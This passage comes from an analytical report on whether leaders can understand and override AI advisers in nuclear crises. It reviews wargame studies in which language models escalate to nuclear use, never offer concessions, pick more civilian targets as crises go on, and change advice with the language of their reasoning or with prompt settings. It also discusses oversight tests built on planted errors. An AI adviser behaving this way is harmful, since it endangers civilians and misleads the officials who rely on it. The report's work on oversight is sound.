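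Because the adviser's output varies, the organisers have to run both versions several times. A drop from five alerts in five runs to one in five supports her answer, but a drop from three to two shows almost nothing. The test covers only the evidence that somebody thinks of, and it does not cover options the adviser never displayed. Things other than evidence can also reverse a language model's advice.

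### How language models behave in simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this research. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in which Rivera's team found no predictable pattern. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with the scenario. All of these models are now several generations old.

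Payne's simulation is the most elaborate. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

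GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its typical peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game and won three-quarters of the games with a deadline. Its two all-out nuclear strikes happened because the simulation's accident rule, which sometimes raises a chosen action to a higher level, escalated steps that were already extreme. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

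These models played leaders in a game with winners and losers, rather than advising one. Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice by asking models to recommend a course of action to a state in one of 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

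Touchent (2026) also used models as advisers in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* and got nearly the opposite result. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions said the leadership expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. Four models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs under every condition.

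Language models recommend nuclear use at rates from under 2% to 100%, depending on the model and, it seems, on how the question is put. The low figure came from single questions that offered "no escalation" as an answer and did not mention winning. A general label such as "cautious" or "hawkish" is therefore nearly useless to a leader, who needs to know what the adviser does in situations like hers, under the instructions it has.

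Touchent's main finding is that a model's advice can depend on the language it uses. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a side that was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied only the language of the model's written reasoning. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The English reasoning typically cited the dominant strategy, while the Japanese reasoning brought up the moral cost, which the prompt never mentioned. A leader could restate the English reasons accurately without learning that they depended on the language. The effect appeared in the three Claude models and one Gemini model, but Touchent tested only one game, so it may not carry over to real briefings.

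People who set up an AI adviser can also change its behavior on purpose. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B, ten times for each setting. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it in fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Both changes also narrowed the spread of results. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

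Their results show that simple settings can steer at least this model. But less escalation does not necessarily mean better judgement, since an adviser that always counsels patience will also do so during a real attack. The finding has mixed implications for the leader's understanding. Lower randomness makes the adviser easier to predict, but a technician's choice of setting, or a sentence in the adviser's instructions, can halve the aggressiveness of the advice before she reads it.

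The advice may also change as a crisis goes on. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models choosing military targets. A score for the civilian deaths their choices would cause averaged 16.5 in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. The models also differed widely, with LLaMA 3.1 choosing about 3.5 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 fewer than one. Choosing targets is a different task from advising on an alert, but staff who learn how the adviser behaves on the first day of a crisis have some reason to check again later.

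The table lists changes that altered the models' choices without adding evidence about the enemy, along with checks the fictional government's staff could make.

| What changed | Effect on the models' choices | A check the staff could make |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline in the scenario (Payne) | GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale ending at 1,000 | Run the adviser again without the deadline |
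| The state receiving the advice (Jensen and colleagues) | Nuclear threat or use in 10% of answers for the United States, 31% for North Korea | Remove or swap the countries' names |
| The language of the reasoning (Touchent) | Launches fell from 93% to 37% for one model | Ask for the analysis in a second language |
| A short instruction to consider de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 | Show the leader the adviser's standing instructions |
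| Nothing: the same question again (Jensen and colleagues) | Nuclear and milder answers mixed in 24% of cases | Run the adviser five times and report the split |

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A real deadline can justify a different choice, and states have different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences between countries bias. But a leader can judge whether the shifts are reasonable in her case only if she knows they happen.

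The leader would most need to know how the adviser handles deadlines and concessions. A nuclear crisis nearly always has a deadline, and people who got used to the adviser in slow exercises may misjudge it in a fast one. Gemini made a similar mistake in the final turn of one of Payne's games that had a time limit. It cited GPT-5.2's record of backing away from its threats and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. The 20 cases in the prediction test should therefore include some with short deadlines. If the adviser never proposes concessions, the leader has to know to ask for them.

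Several of the checks require running the adviser again, which a leader may not have time for in a crisis. Staff can do most of them beforehand, but they have to repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model, because an official who understood the old version may not understand the new one. Jensen and colleagues warn that such findings hold only for the versions tested.

### Whether explanations improve judgement or only confidence

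Designers usually try to make advice understandable by attaching an explanation. An explanation helps if it lets people tell good advice from bad, but does harm if it makes them accept both more readily. Even then, they may feel that they understand the advice better.

There is less evidence that explanations help decision-makers understand AI advice than the demand for them suggests. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it is correct, and that people scrutinise a system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A leader who already favours an alert may therefore read the case for one less carefully.

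Their experiment separates agreement with a decision from agreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family, and three AI advisers replied to each one. The researchers tailored the advisers to each participant using a questionnaire about values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, in 40% of choices. That preference weakened when they chose advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% when the adviser would be consulted to 38% when it would act on its own.

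The experiment measured which adviser people preferred, and its questions had no right or wrong answers, so it cannot show that sharing reasons improves decisions. The 40% could reflect a healthy willingness to hear a contrary recommendation. It could equally mean that people like an adviser that uses their moral language, which a fluent system could do while giving bad advice.

In a crisis, a leader who agrees with the adviser for different reasons may not foresee when its advice will change. Suppose the invented adviser recommends holding because the radar tracks are too slow for missiles, while the leader wants to hold because she doubts that the neighbour would attack during peace talks. If faster tracks appear the next day, the adviser will recommend an alert, and she will be surprised because her own reason for holding hasn't changed. A leader can agree with every recommendation for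 a year without understanding the adviser, so the assessor should ask for her reasons even when she accepts the advice.

Explanations also differ in whether anyone can use them. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems that recommend drug doses or place students in courses. The participants described 60 actions they might take based on 12 kinds of information. Some were checks outside the system, such as calling the pharmacist or another teacher. Others were changes in their own thinking. When asked what they would do after seeing which variables the system used, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

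That reply describes confidence without any check behind it. Mansi and colleagues count such changes of belief as a legitimate kind of action, and extra trust may be deserved for a well-tested dosage system. For a nuclear alert, an explanation is more useful if staff can act on it. Staff who read "Two radars report tracks, and the northern station has not confirmed" know whom to call, while "High confidence based on multiple indicators" gives them nothing to do. Interviews about a mock screen cannot show whether either kind of explanation would lead to better decisions, and the researchers note that there is no consensus on what explanations should contain.

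Asking for an explanation may change the advice. In Touchent's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs of the winning scenario. When he also instructed the model to write out all its analysis in English, the rate was 93%. He suggests that deliberate analysis in English strengthened the model's tendency to reason in terms of winning. This result comes from one model and one scenario, but if a government tests its adviser without explanations and then turns them on, the adviser may behave differently than it did in testing.

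The organisers of the invented exercises could find out whether explanations help with their own system by showing them to the staff in a random half of a new set of cases. In every case, the staff would say whether they think the advice is right and how confident they are. If explanations help, the staff should be better at spotting wrong advice when they have them. If explanations only make the staff more confident, whether the advice is right or wrong, they are making things worse. This test would not measure whether the staff go on to reject advice they doubt.

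### Leaders do not fully understand human advisers either

A president cannot directly observe a general's reasoning. The general may give reasons other than the real ones, omit an option because his service dislikes it, or sound surer than he is. Governments accept this, so requiring leaders to fully understand an AI adviser would hold it to a standard that no human adviser meets. Payne draws the same parallel, noting that researchers cannot directly observe how reasoning leads to choices in people either.

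AI advice can be easier to inspect than a human adviser's. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have given Donald Trump before he joined Israel's attack on Iran, using only material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. The memo gave probabilities for four scenarios, including 10–15% for a rapid political collapse in Iran and 40–50% for a prolonged regional war, and predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. De Waal does not know what the real adviser, Marco Rubio, told the president, but anyone can read Claude's memo and dispute its numbers. De Waal wrote the prompt after the attack, and although he checked the dates of the sources, the model could still have drawn on later events.

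The objection succeeds against any demand for full understanding, but it is weaker against the tests described here, because leaders understand human advisers mainly through things those tests measure. A prime minister who has worked with a defence chief for three years knows roughly what he will recommend, which arguments persuade him and where he tends to be wrong. She can also ask a rival official to explain what he has left out. She expects him to give the same advice if she asks again ten minutes later with no new information, or if he does his thinking in another language. Many current language models are not that consistent.

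How well people meet this standard is less certain. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and they point out that experts disagree sharply with one another. A tired general may also contradict himself. Human staff might therefore not score 20 out of 20 on the prediction test.

To make the comparison fair, the organisers can give the same 20 written crises to the human analysts from the exercises without the AI adviser, and ask the leader's staff to predict the analysts' advice too. If the staff predict it no better than they predicted the AI adviser's, the score of 13 points to a problem with advice in general, not with the AI adviser in particular. If they predict it much better, the comparison with human advisers no longer justifies the AI adviser's score.

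## Working out how much time is left to deliberate

A leader who knows which questions to ask about an AI adviser's recommendation still needs time to ask them. An assessor can use a time budget to estimate how much time the leader has to deliberate, starting with the whole decision window and subtracting the minutes people need to detect the threat, assess it, check the assessment, bring the leader and her advisers together, and transmit her order.

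### The budget in the invented crisis

In the invented crisis, a missile takes 30 minutes from launch to impact, and the head of government's order has to reach the forces before impact. Sensors need 2 minutes to detect a launch. Without the AI adviser, the staff take 8 minutes to assess the signals, 3 to get the head of government and her advisers on a call, and 5 to transmit the order. That leaves 30 − 2 − 8 − 3 − 5 = 12 minutes to deliberate.

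The AI adviser finishes its assessment in 2 minutes instead of 8, which leaves 18 minutes for the staff to check it and the leader to deliberate. The staff must check it, for instance by calling a radar crew or by running the system again without data from a doubtful satellite. If the check takes *c* minutes, the leader has 18 − *c* minutes to deliberate, so the adviser gains her time only if the check takes less than 6 minutes. In the 40 exercises with the adviser, the check takes 7 minutes on average, which leaves her 11 minutes, one less than she has without the adviser.

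| Step | Minutes without the adviser | Minutes with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | 30 | 30 |
| Detecting the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing it | 8 | 2 |
| Checking the assessment | Part of the 8 | 7 |
| Convening the leader and advisers | 3 | 3 |
| Transmitting the order | 5 | 5 |
| Left to deliberate | 12 | 11 |

The human analysts question one another as they work, so they have no separate line for checking. If the adviser's column left out the check, the table would compare a checked assessment with an unchecked one.

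The average also hides differences between exercises. If the checks ranged from 4 to 12 minutes, the leader would have had 14 minutes to deliberate in one exercise and 6 in another. If the staff skipped the check, she would have had 18 minutes, the best possible score. The organisers therefore have to record what the staff did during each check as well as how long it took.

Subtracting one step after another is a simplification, because the steps can overlap. Staff could call the leader while others are still assessing the signals, which would leave her 15 minutes without the adviser and 14 with it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress required, argues that officials would often go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options. If the leader takes part in the check, some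 of those 7 minutes are deliberation, since she is helping to find out whether the attack is real. The organisers should note when she joined the call and what she heard.

Estimates for the United States leave less time than the invented case. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis gives the president 2 to 3 minutes at best to weigh options if US land-based missiles are to launch before Russian warheads arrive, about half an hour after their own launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, put it at 10 minutes at most (The Japan Times, 2017). Estimates also depend on the endpoint used. Launching takes about 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. But a 1975 RAND Corporation report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision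 until the land-based missiles reached high altitude.

Missiles fired between neighbouring countries may also arrive in well under 30 minutes. With a 20-minute window, the hypothetical leader would have 2 minutes to deliberate without the adviser and 1 minute with it. The adviser still takes up one minute, but that is now half of her time.

### Whether AI buys leaders time

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that using AI for early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more data. She also warns that a false alarm from a system nobody can explain could be devastating. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to confirm threats sooner and to reduce false alarms by combining data from many sensors. Participants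 in workshops that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on broadly agreed that AI was already in use in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing.

Faster assessment gives the leader more time only if nobody uses the saved minutes for something else. Saltini and her co-authors report that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, sees AI as a way to ensure "quicker decisions". Deciding faster may use up the minutes that Messmer hopes to give back to leaders.

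Amoroso and colleagues cite the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, to support the expectation that AI would give leaders more time. But the passage they cite, a note in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends AI for early warning and for combining sensor data, to validate single detections and potentially eliminate false ones. It does not mention more time for leaders. The chapter warns that AI-enabled systems will probably speed up war and reduce the time available for de-escalation.

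Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the system's advice may use up the time it saved, because the check would be slow for three reasons. A good test record shows the system's average accuracy, but not whether a particular warning is right. Machine-learning systems can make mistakes that no person would make, as researchers have shown by feeding them deliberately misleading inputs. It is also hard to see how such a system reached its answer, so finding out its reasons takes still more time.

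A hypothetical example shows why accuracy alone cannot replace the check. Suppose a system judges 10,000 harmless signals a year and mistakes one for an attack. It judges 99.99% of them correctly, but if real attacks come once in 50 years, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false. The proportion of false alarms would be lower during a crisis, when a real attack is more likely, but the staff could not tell how much lower from the accuracy figure.

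The reply is a sound warning, but Amoroso and colleagues took no measurements and say only that checking "may offset" the gain. The length of the check depends on the system and its users. If the hypothetical adviser named the sensors behind its warning and connected the staff directly to the radar crews, the check might fall to 4 minutes, leaving the leader 14. Practice could also shorten it, although the staff might just become careless. The dispute therefore depends on how long the check takes, which a government can find out by timing its own staff. It has to time them again whenever the system changes.

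The budget leaves out the benefit of AI correctly dismissing false alarms, such as a flock of birds, before they reach the leader. It also leaves out real launches that the system dismisses by mistake. Warning staff already trade accuracy for speed without AI. The Nautilus Institute (2026) summarises an American instruction that allows possible false alarms in warning for regional forces in exchange for more time to alert the troops.

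Chambers and colleagues describe two ways a short window can lead to a bad decision. Leaders may misread the situation and order a strike they should not have, or be too unsure to act in time. In the invented crisis, spending extra minutes on checking reduces the danger of alerting forces over a false alarm, but delays the alert if the attack is real.

### Time that is short by nature and time that people make short

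Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, such as the flight time of a missile, from induced scarcity, which they illustrate with officers whose superiors press them to keep up with a machine. An assessor should treat the two differently, because a government can end induced scarcity by changing its instructions, but can only respond to inherent scarcity by using the available time better.

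Even the missile's deadline depends partly on policy, because it binds a leader only if her forces have to act before impact. Chambers and colleagues point out that the deadline matters mainly for missiles in silos, which cannot move. Submarines on patrol are hard to find, and a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information. If the invented government kept most of its weapons at sea, its leader could wait to see whether anything landed. Chambers and colleagues recommend making forces more survivable for this reason, but they oppose giving up prompt launch altogether because they think it helps deter attacks. An assessor can record that the 30-minute limit comes partly from the government's own plans without settling that argument.

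Rivals can also shorten the time for deliberation. NSCAI warned that competition could push states towards weapons that react faster and leave less time for human oversight. Arms control experts told the commission in November 2020 that relying too heavily on AI for command in battle could cause hasty escalation, and that the danger would grow if both sides did it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. If the invented neighbour bought a system that let it act within ten minutes, the head of government might feel that she had to decide in ten minutes too, although the missiles would fly no faster than before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, recommends that AI support decisions without necessarily speeding them up, and that nuclear powers improve their crisis communications so that neither side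 feels this pressure.

### What the reports about Gaza can and cannot show

The best-known allegation that superiors shortened the time for deliberation concerns Israeli target reviews in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts by anonymous sources in the Israeli army, which Amoroso and colleagues summarise. One source said that automation had raised the output of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another complained of being judged by output and compared the work to a factory. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The system's reported error rate was about 10%.

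The army, which denies using AI to identify militants, said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Reviews could still have taken 20 seconds if commanders did not enforce those rules, and nobody outside the army can check the allegations against its records, so it remains unclear how long the reviews took. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that it is hard to identify what part such a system played in any particular use of force without privileged access, and they treat the reported cases as signs of a trend.

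If the accounts are accurate, they show that an army can require human approval and still leave the approver almost nothing to do. Twenty seconds is enough to check a person's sex but not to examine the evidence that he is a fighter, so an assessor should ask what people can do in the time they have.

They are weak evidence about a head of government, who has no superior pressing her for output. The analysts who vet missile warnings have more in common with the officers in Gaza. They too may see a stream of machine-sorted signals, nearly all harmless, and their superiors may come to expect a certain pace. In the invented exercises, the organisers should time the warning staff on quiet days as well as in crises, because staff who are used to clearing each signal in a few seconds may clear a dangerous one just as fast.

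### Five missiles in 1983 and six days in 1962

Messmer recounts why Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet system's warning of an American missile attack in September 1983. The system showed only five missiles, but Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more, and he knew the system was new and largely untested. He did not report an attack, and the system turned out to have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. His superiors later reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

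Petrov had only minutes, but he used information that the system lacked. His judgement also depended on the particular error. Had the false alarm shown hundreds of missiles, their number would have been evidence of a real attack. In the American false alarm of 1979, the training tape simulated a full-scale Soviet attack.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how leaders can use days, rather than minutes, to deliberate. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and that day he leaned towards bombing them. He and his advisers kept the discovery secret and argued for most of a week about air strikes, an invasion, diplomacy and a naval blockade. His military chiefs pressed for an attack, while others objected that a surprise strike would resemble Pearl Harbor. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October. In December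 he said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within the first 24 hours.

After six days, American officials still did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads, which would have made an invasion far more dangerous than they supposed. The number of minutes available is a poor measure of deliberation because people can use them well or badly, and because extra time helps little if everyone involved lacks the same fact. Chambers and colleagues call relieving time pressure "not an end in itself", and list bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information among the other causes of miscalculation. A leader with 11 minutes who spends ten of them reading the AI adviser's screen may deliberate less than Petrov did.

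The time budget is still useful as a lower limit. If the leader has 1 minute left, as in the 20-minute version of the invented crisis, the assessor can conclude from the time alone that there was hardly any discussion. If she has several minutes, the assessor also has to look at what happened in them.

### Signs of deliberation that observers can record

Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, so historians can hear who proposed what and who objected. The organisers of the exercises can also record the leader's calls and look for signs that she and her staff weighed the decision. They need to decide beforehand what counts as deliberation, or they will tend to find it wherever they liked the outcome.

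| Sign | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives raised | Somebody proposes telephoning the other capital, which is not on the adviser's list | Somebody reads out the adviser's options |
| Questions put to the adviser | "Would you still recommend an alert without the satellite data?" | "Can you show that again?" |
| Dissent heard | An adviser argues against the order the leader favours, and she responds before giving it | An objection that reaches her after the order |
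| Outside information used | Somebody mentions this morning's message from the neighbour | Somebody repeats a figure from the screen |

Two people should score each recording separately, without knowing whether the attack in the scenario was real. If they often disagree, the definitions are too loose.

Suppose that somebody raised an alternative beyond the listed options in 11 of the 20 exercises without the adviser, but in only 10 of the 40 with it. If the adviser made no difference, chance would make alternatives at least this much rarer with the adviser only about 2% of the time. The leader had 12 minutes without the adviser and 11 with it, and that difference is unlikely to explain the gap. The adviser's list may have discouraged people from thinking of anything else.

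People may also have added less to the adviser's lists because those lists were better than the human staff's. To find out, the organisers can ask experienced officials who did not take part which sensible options are missing from each set of lists. If the adviser's lists lack the telephone call as often as the staff's lists do, the officials who worked with the adviser were overlooking something that others noticed.

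These signs can mislead in both directions. An experienced leader may weigh an objection silently, and a group that argues loudly may have already decided. Officials who know that observers are counting questions will ask more. A government could assign somebody to object in every exercise, and that might be worth doing, since people sometimes find a real problem while playing a part. The observers should still check whether anyone waited for the answer. If the leader asks whether a second radar has confirmed the tracks but gives the order before the reply arrives, the observers should not count the question as deliberation.

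## Testing the ability to intervene, and what override rates show

If a leader asks whether a second radar has confirmed the missile tracks and learns that it has not, she must be able to reject the AI adviser's recommendation. That requires the authority to refuse, a workable alternative, and freedom from any penalty for refusing. A government can easily grant the authority, but the other two take preparation. The most obvious test, counting how often people refuse, is easy to misread.

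### What a refusal requires

The head of government in the invented crisis has the authority to refuse, but people earlier in the decision chain may not. According to a description in SIGNAL Media, an American defence magazine, commanders using Gospel, a system that recommends targets to the Israeli army, "may choose to disregard the recommendations". Petrov had no such permission in 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that his console showed an alert at the system's highest confidence level, and that protocol required him to report it immediately. An assessor should read the standing orders and then ask the duty officers, one at a time, what they may do if they think a warning is false. If the orders let them hold a warning back but half of them believe they must pass it on, their authority is only formal.

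A workable alternative is something else the leader can order, along with information to base it on. Holding needs no preparation, so she can always refuse a recommendation to alert. But if she distrusts the adviser's whole assessment of the crisis, she needs another one, and she has to ask for it early. In the exercises with the adviser, she joins the call 14 minutes after launch and must decide by minute 25 for her order to reach the forces in time. Human analysts need 8 minutes to assess the signals from scratch. If she asks them as soon as she joins, they answer at minute 22, which leaves her 3 minutes to decide. If she asks after minute 17, their answer comes too late.

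The government could avoid this by having analysts work alongside the adviser from the start, which would give her a second opinion by minute 10. This takes more staff, but it also keeps them in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise automated systems for long periods lose the skills they need to take over. Their evidence comes mostly from people who write or program with AI, but if the same happens to warning analysts, the 8 minutes will grow. The organisers can find out by switching the adviser off halfway through an exercise and timing the staff.

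Refusing can also carry a penalty, as Petrov's reprimand shows. Nobody would reprimand a head of government, but she may face an inquiry, and a rejected warning would look terrible if missiles landed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If so, she should find it easier to refuse a recommendation to alert than a recommendation to hold, because refusing to alert means waiting. A written recommendation may cancel that advantage, because critics would say that she overruled the system, which makes waiting sound like an act. An assessor can look for penalties among lower-ranking officials by checking what happened to those who refused advice in earlier exercises, including whether their commanders questioned them longer than they questioned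 those who accepted it.

But refusing advice is not good in itself. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace them partly to an automated identification error and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading and shot the aircraft down.

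Sometimes the safest policy is not to intervene. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy can justify that rule with a long record of launches, but no government has such a record for AI advice on nuclear alerts.

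### Two groups with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of cases in which the person decides against the AI adviser's recommendation. In the invented exercises, the leader does so in 6 of the 40 cases with the adviser, or 15%. She might be approving nearly everything without thinking, or the adviser might nearly always be right and she might agree with it for good reasons. A rate of 60% would be just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect independent judgement or a general distrust of machines.

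The organisers can tell these apart if they know which advice was wrong. In the invented case they planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", in 10 of the 40 recommendations. For example, they had the adviser recommend an alert when one radar showed tracks and the other showed none. The other 30 were sound, meaning that a well-informed official could have defended them on the facts of the scenario. The leader and her staff caught 4 of the 10 planted errors and rejected 2 of the 30 sound recommendations.

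Now suppose that a second group of officials, also invented, goes through the same 40 exercises.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 2 of 30 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The second group refuses as often as the first but mostly refuses the wrong recommendations. Its refusals look no better than chance, since six recommendations rejected at random would include at most one planted error about 53% of the time. The first group's refusals do look better than chance, since six random rejections would include four or more planted errors only about 2.6% of the time.

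A short formula shows how the single figure hides this. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice that people catch, and *r* the share of sound advice that they reject, then

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

For the first group this gives 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.15, and for the second 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.15. With a real adviser, *w* might be far smaller. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a group that catches every error has an override rate only one percentage point higher than a group that catches none, assuming both reject sound advice equally often. The override rate alone therefore shows almost nothing about whether officials can spot bad advice, so governments should report *c* and *r* separately.

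Two override rates can be nearly the same while the quality of the decisions behind them differs greatly. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 warnings that prescribing software gave to clinicians treating outpatients. Clinicians overrode 53% of the warnings, including 77% of those about patients' allergies and 78% of those about doses for patients with weak kidneys. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The study is old, and prescribing warnings of that period are much simpler than a modern AI adviser, but the point about override rates carries over.

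Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how the rate of disagreement changes over time, since a decline could mean that reviewers are tiring and giving in. It could also mean that the supplier has improved the system or that staff have learned to trust it where it is reliable. A falling rate is a good reason to test reviewers with more planted errors, but it can't replace those tests.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as an override. If the adviser recommends a full alert and the leader sends crews to their posts without readying any weapons, she has rejected part of the advice. Counting her order as acceptance would understate her independence, and counting it as refusal would overstate it, so partial refusals need a separate category.

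The direction of each error also matters. An adviser can wrongly recommend an alert during a false alarm or wrongly recommend holding during a real attack. Suppose five of the ten planted errors are of each kind, and the first group catches four of the wrong alerts and none of the wrong holds. Its 40% rate wouldn't show that it caught errors only when the adviser recommended an alert.

### How many planted errors a test needs

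Ten planted errors are too few to measure a catch rate well. The first group caught four, or 40%, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates consistent with this result, runs from about 12% to 74%. Officials with a true catch rate of 12% would still catch four or more in about one of every 40 such tests, and officials with a true rate of 74% would catch four or fewer about as often.

Even the gap between the groups could be luck. If two equally able groups caught five errors between them, the split would be four to one or five to none about 30% of the time.

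The number of planted errors needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The assessor doesn't know *p* beforehand, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. At ten planted errors a year, the test would take almost ten years. By then the country might have a new leader, and the supplier would surely have replaced the adviser.

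A group of officials that caught all ten planted errors might still have a true catch rate as low as 69%. To show with 95% confidence that officials catch at least 95% of errors, the organisers would need 59 catches in a row.

No head of government will sit through 96 simulated crises, but a duty officer can vet 96 signals in a few days. The organisers can therefore get reasonably precise figures for the people who vet warnings and much rougher ones for the leader. Her result should be reported as "4 of 10, interval 12% to 74%", with a note on which errors she missed. The ten cases are also not fully independent, since the same few people make all the decisions and may miss similar errors for the same reason.

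A planted error tests judgement only if somebody could have caught it. Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds of their experiment, where participants had enough information to check the answer themselves. In the invented crisis, the organisers should ensure that a radar crew, an analyst or a message from the other capital could reveal each mistake before the deadline. Otherwise staff could catch the mistake only by luck, and missing it would not be evidence of poor judgement.

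Planting many errors also makes people more alert than normal. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people followed wrong automated advice more often when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials who see bad advice in a quarter of their exercises will learn to expect it, so they will probably be better at catching errors in the exercises than they would be after three years of correct advice. The organisers could hide the planted errors among many more routine, sound cases, but they would have to run more exercises.

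Mitchell and colleagues also raise the problem of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Staff who know that assessors score them on the errors they catch can improve their score by rejecting more of everything, so assessors also have to count the sound recommendations that staff reject. Assessors should plant errors only in exercises, because a false warning that leaked into the real system could cause another alarm like the American one of 1979.

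### What experiments have found

Missing a planted error may be a sign of automation bias, and rejecting a sound recommendation may be a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Researchers have looked for both in military tasks, with conflicting results.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant practised five times and then classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which they described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

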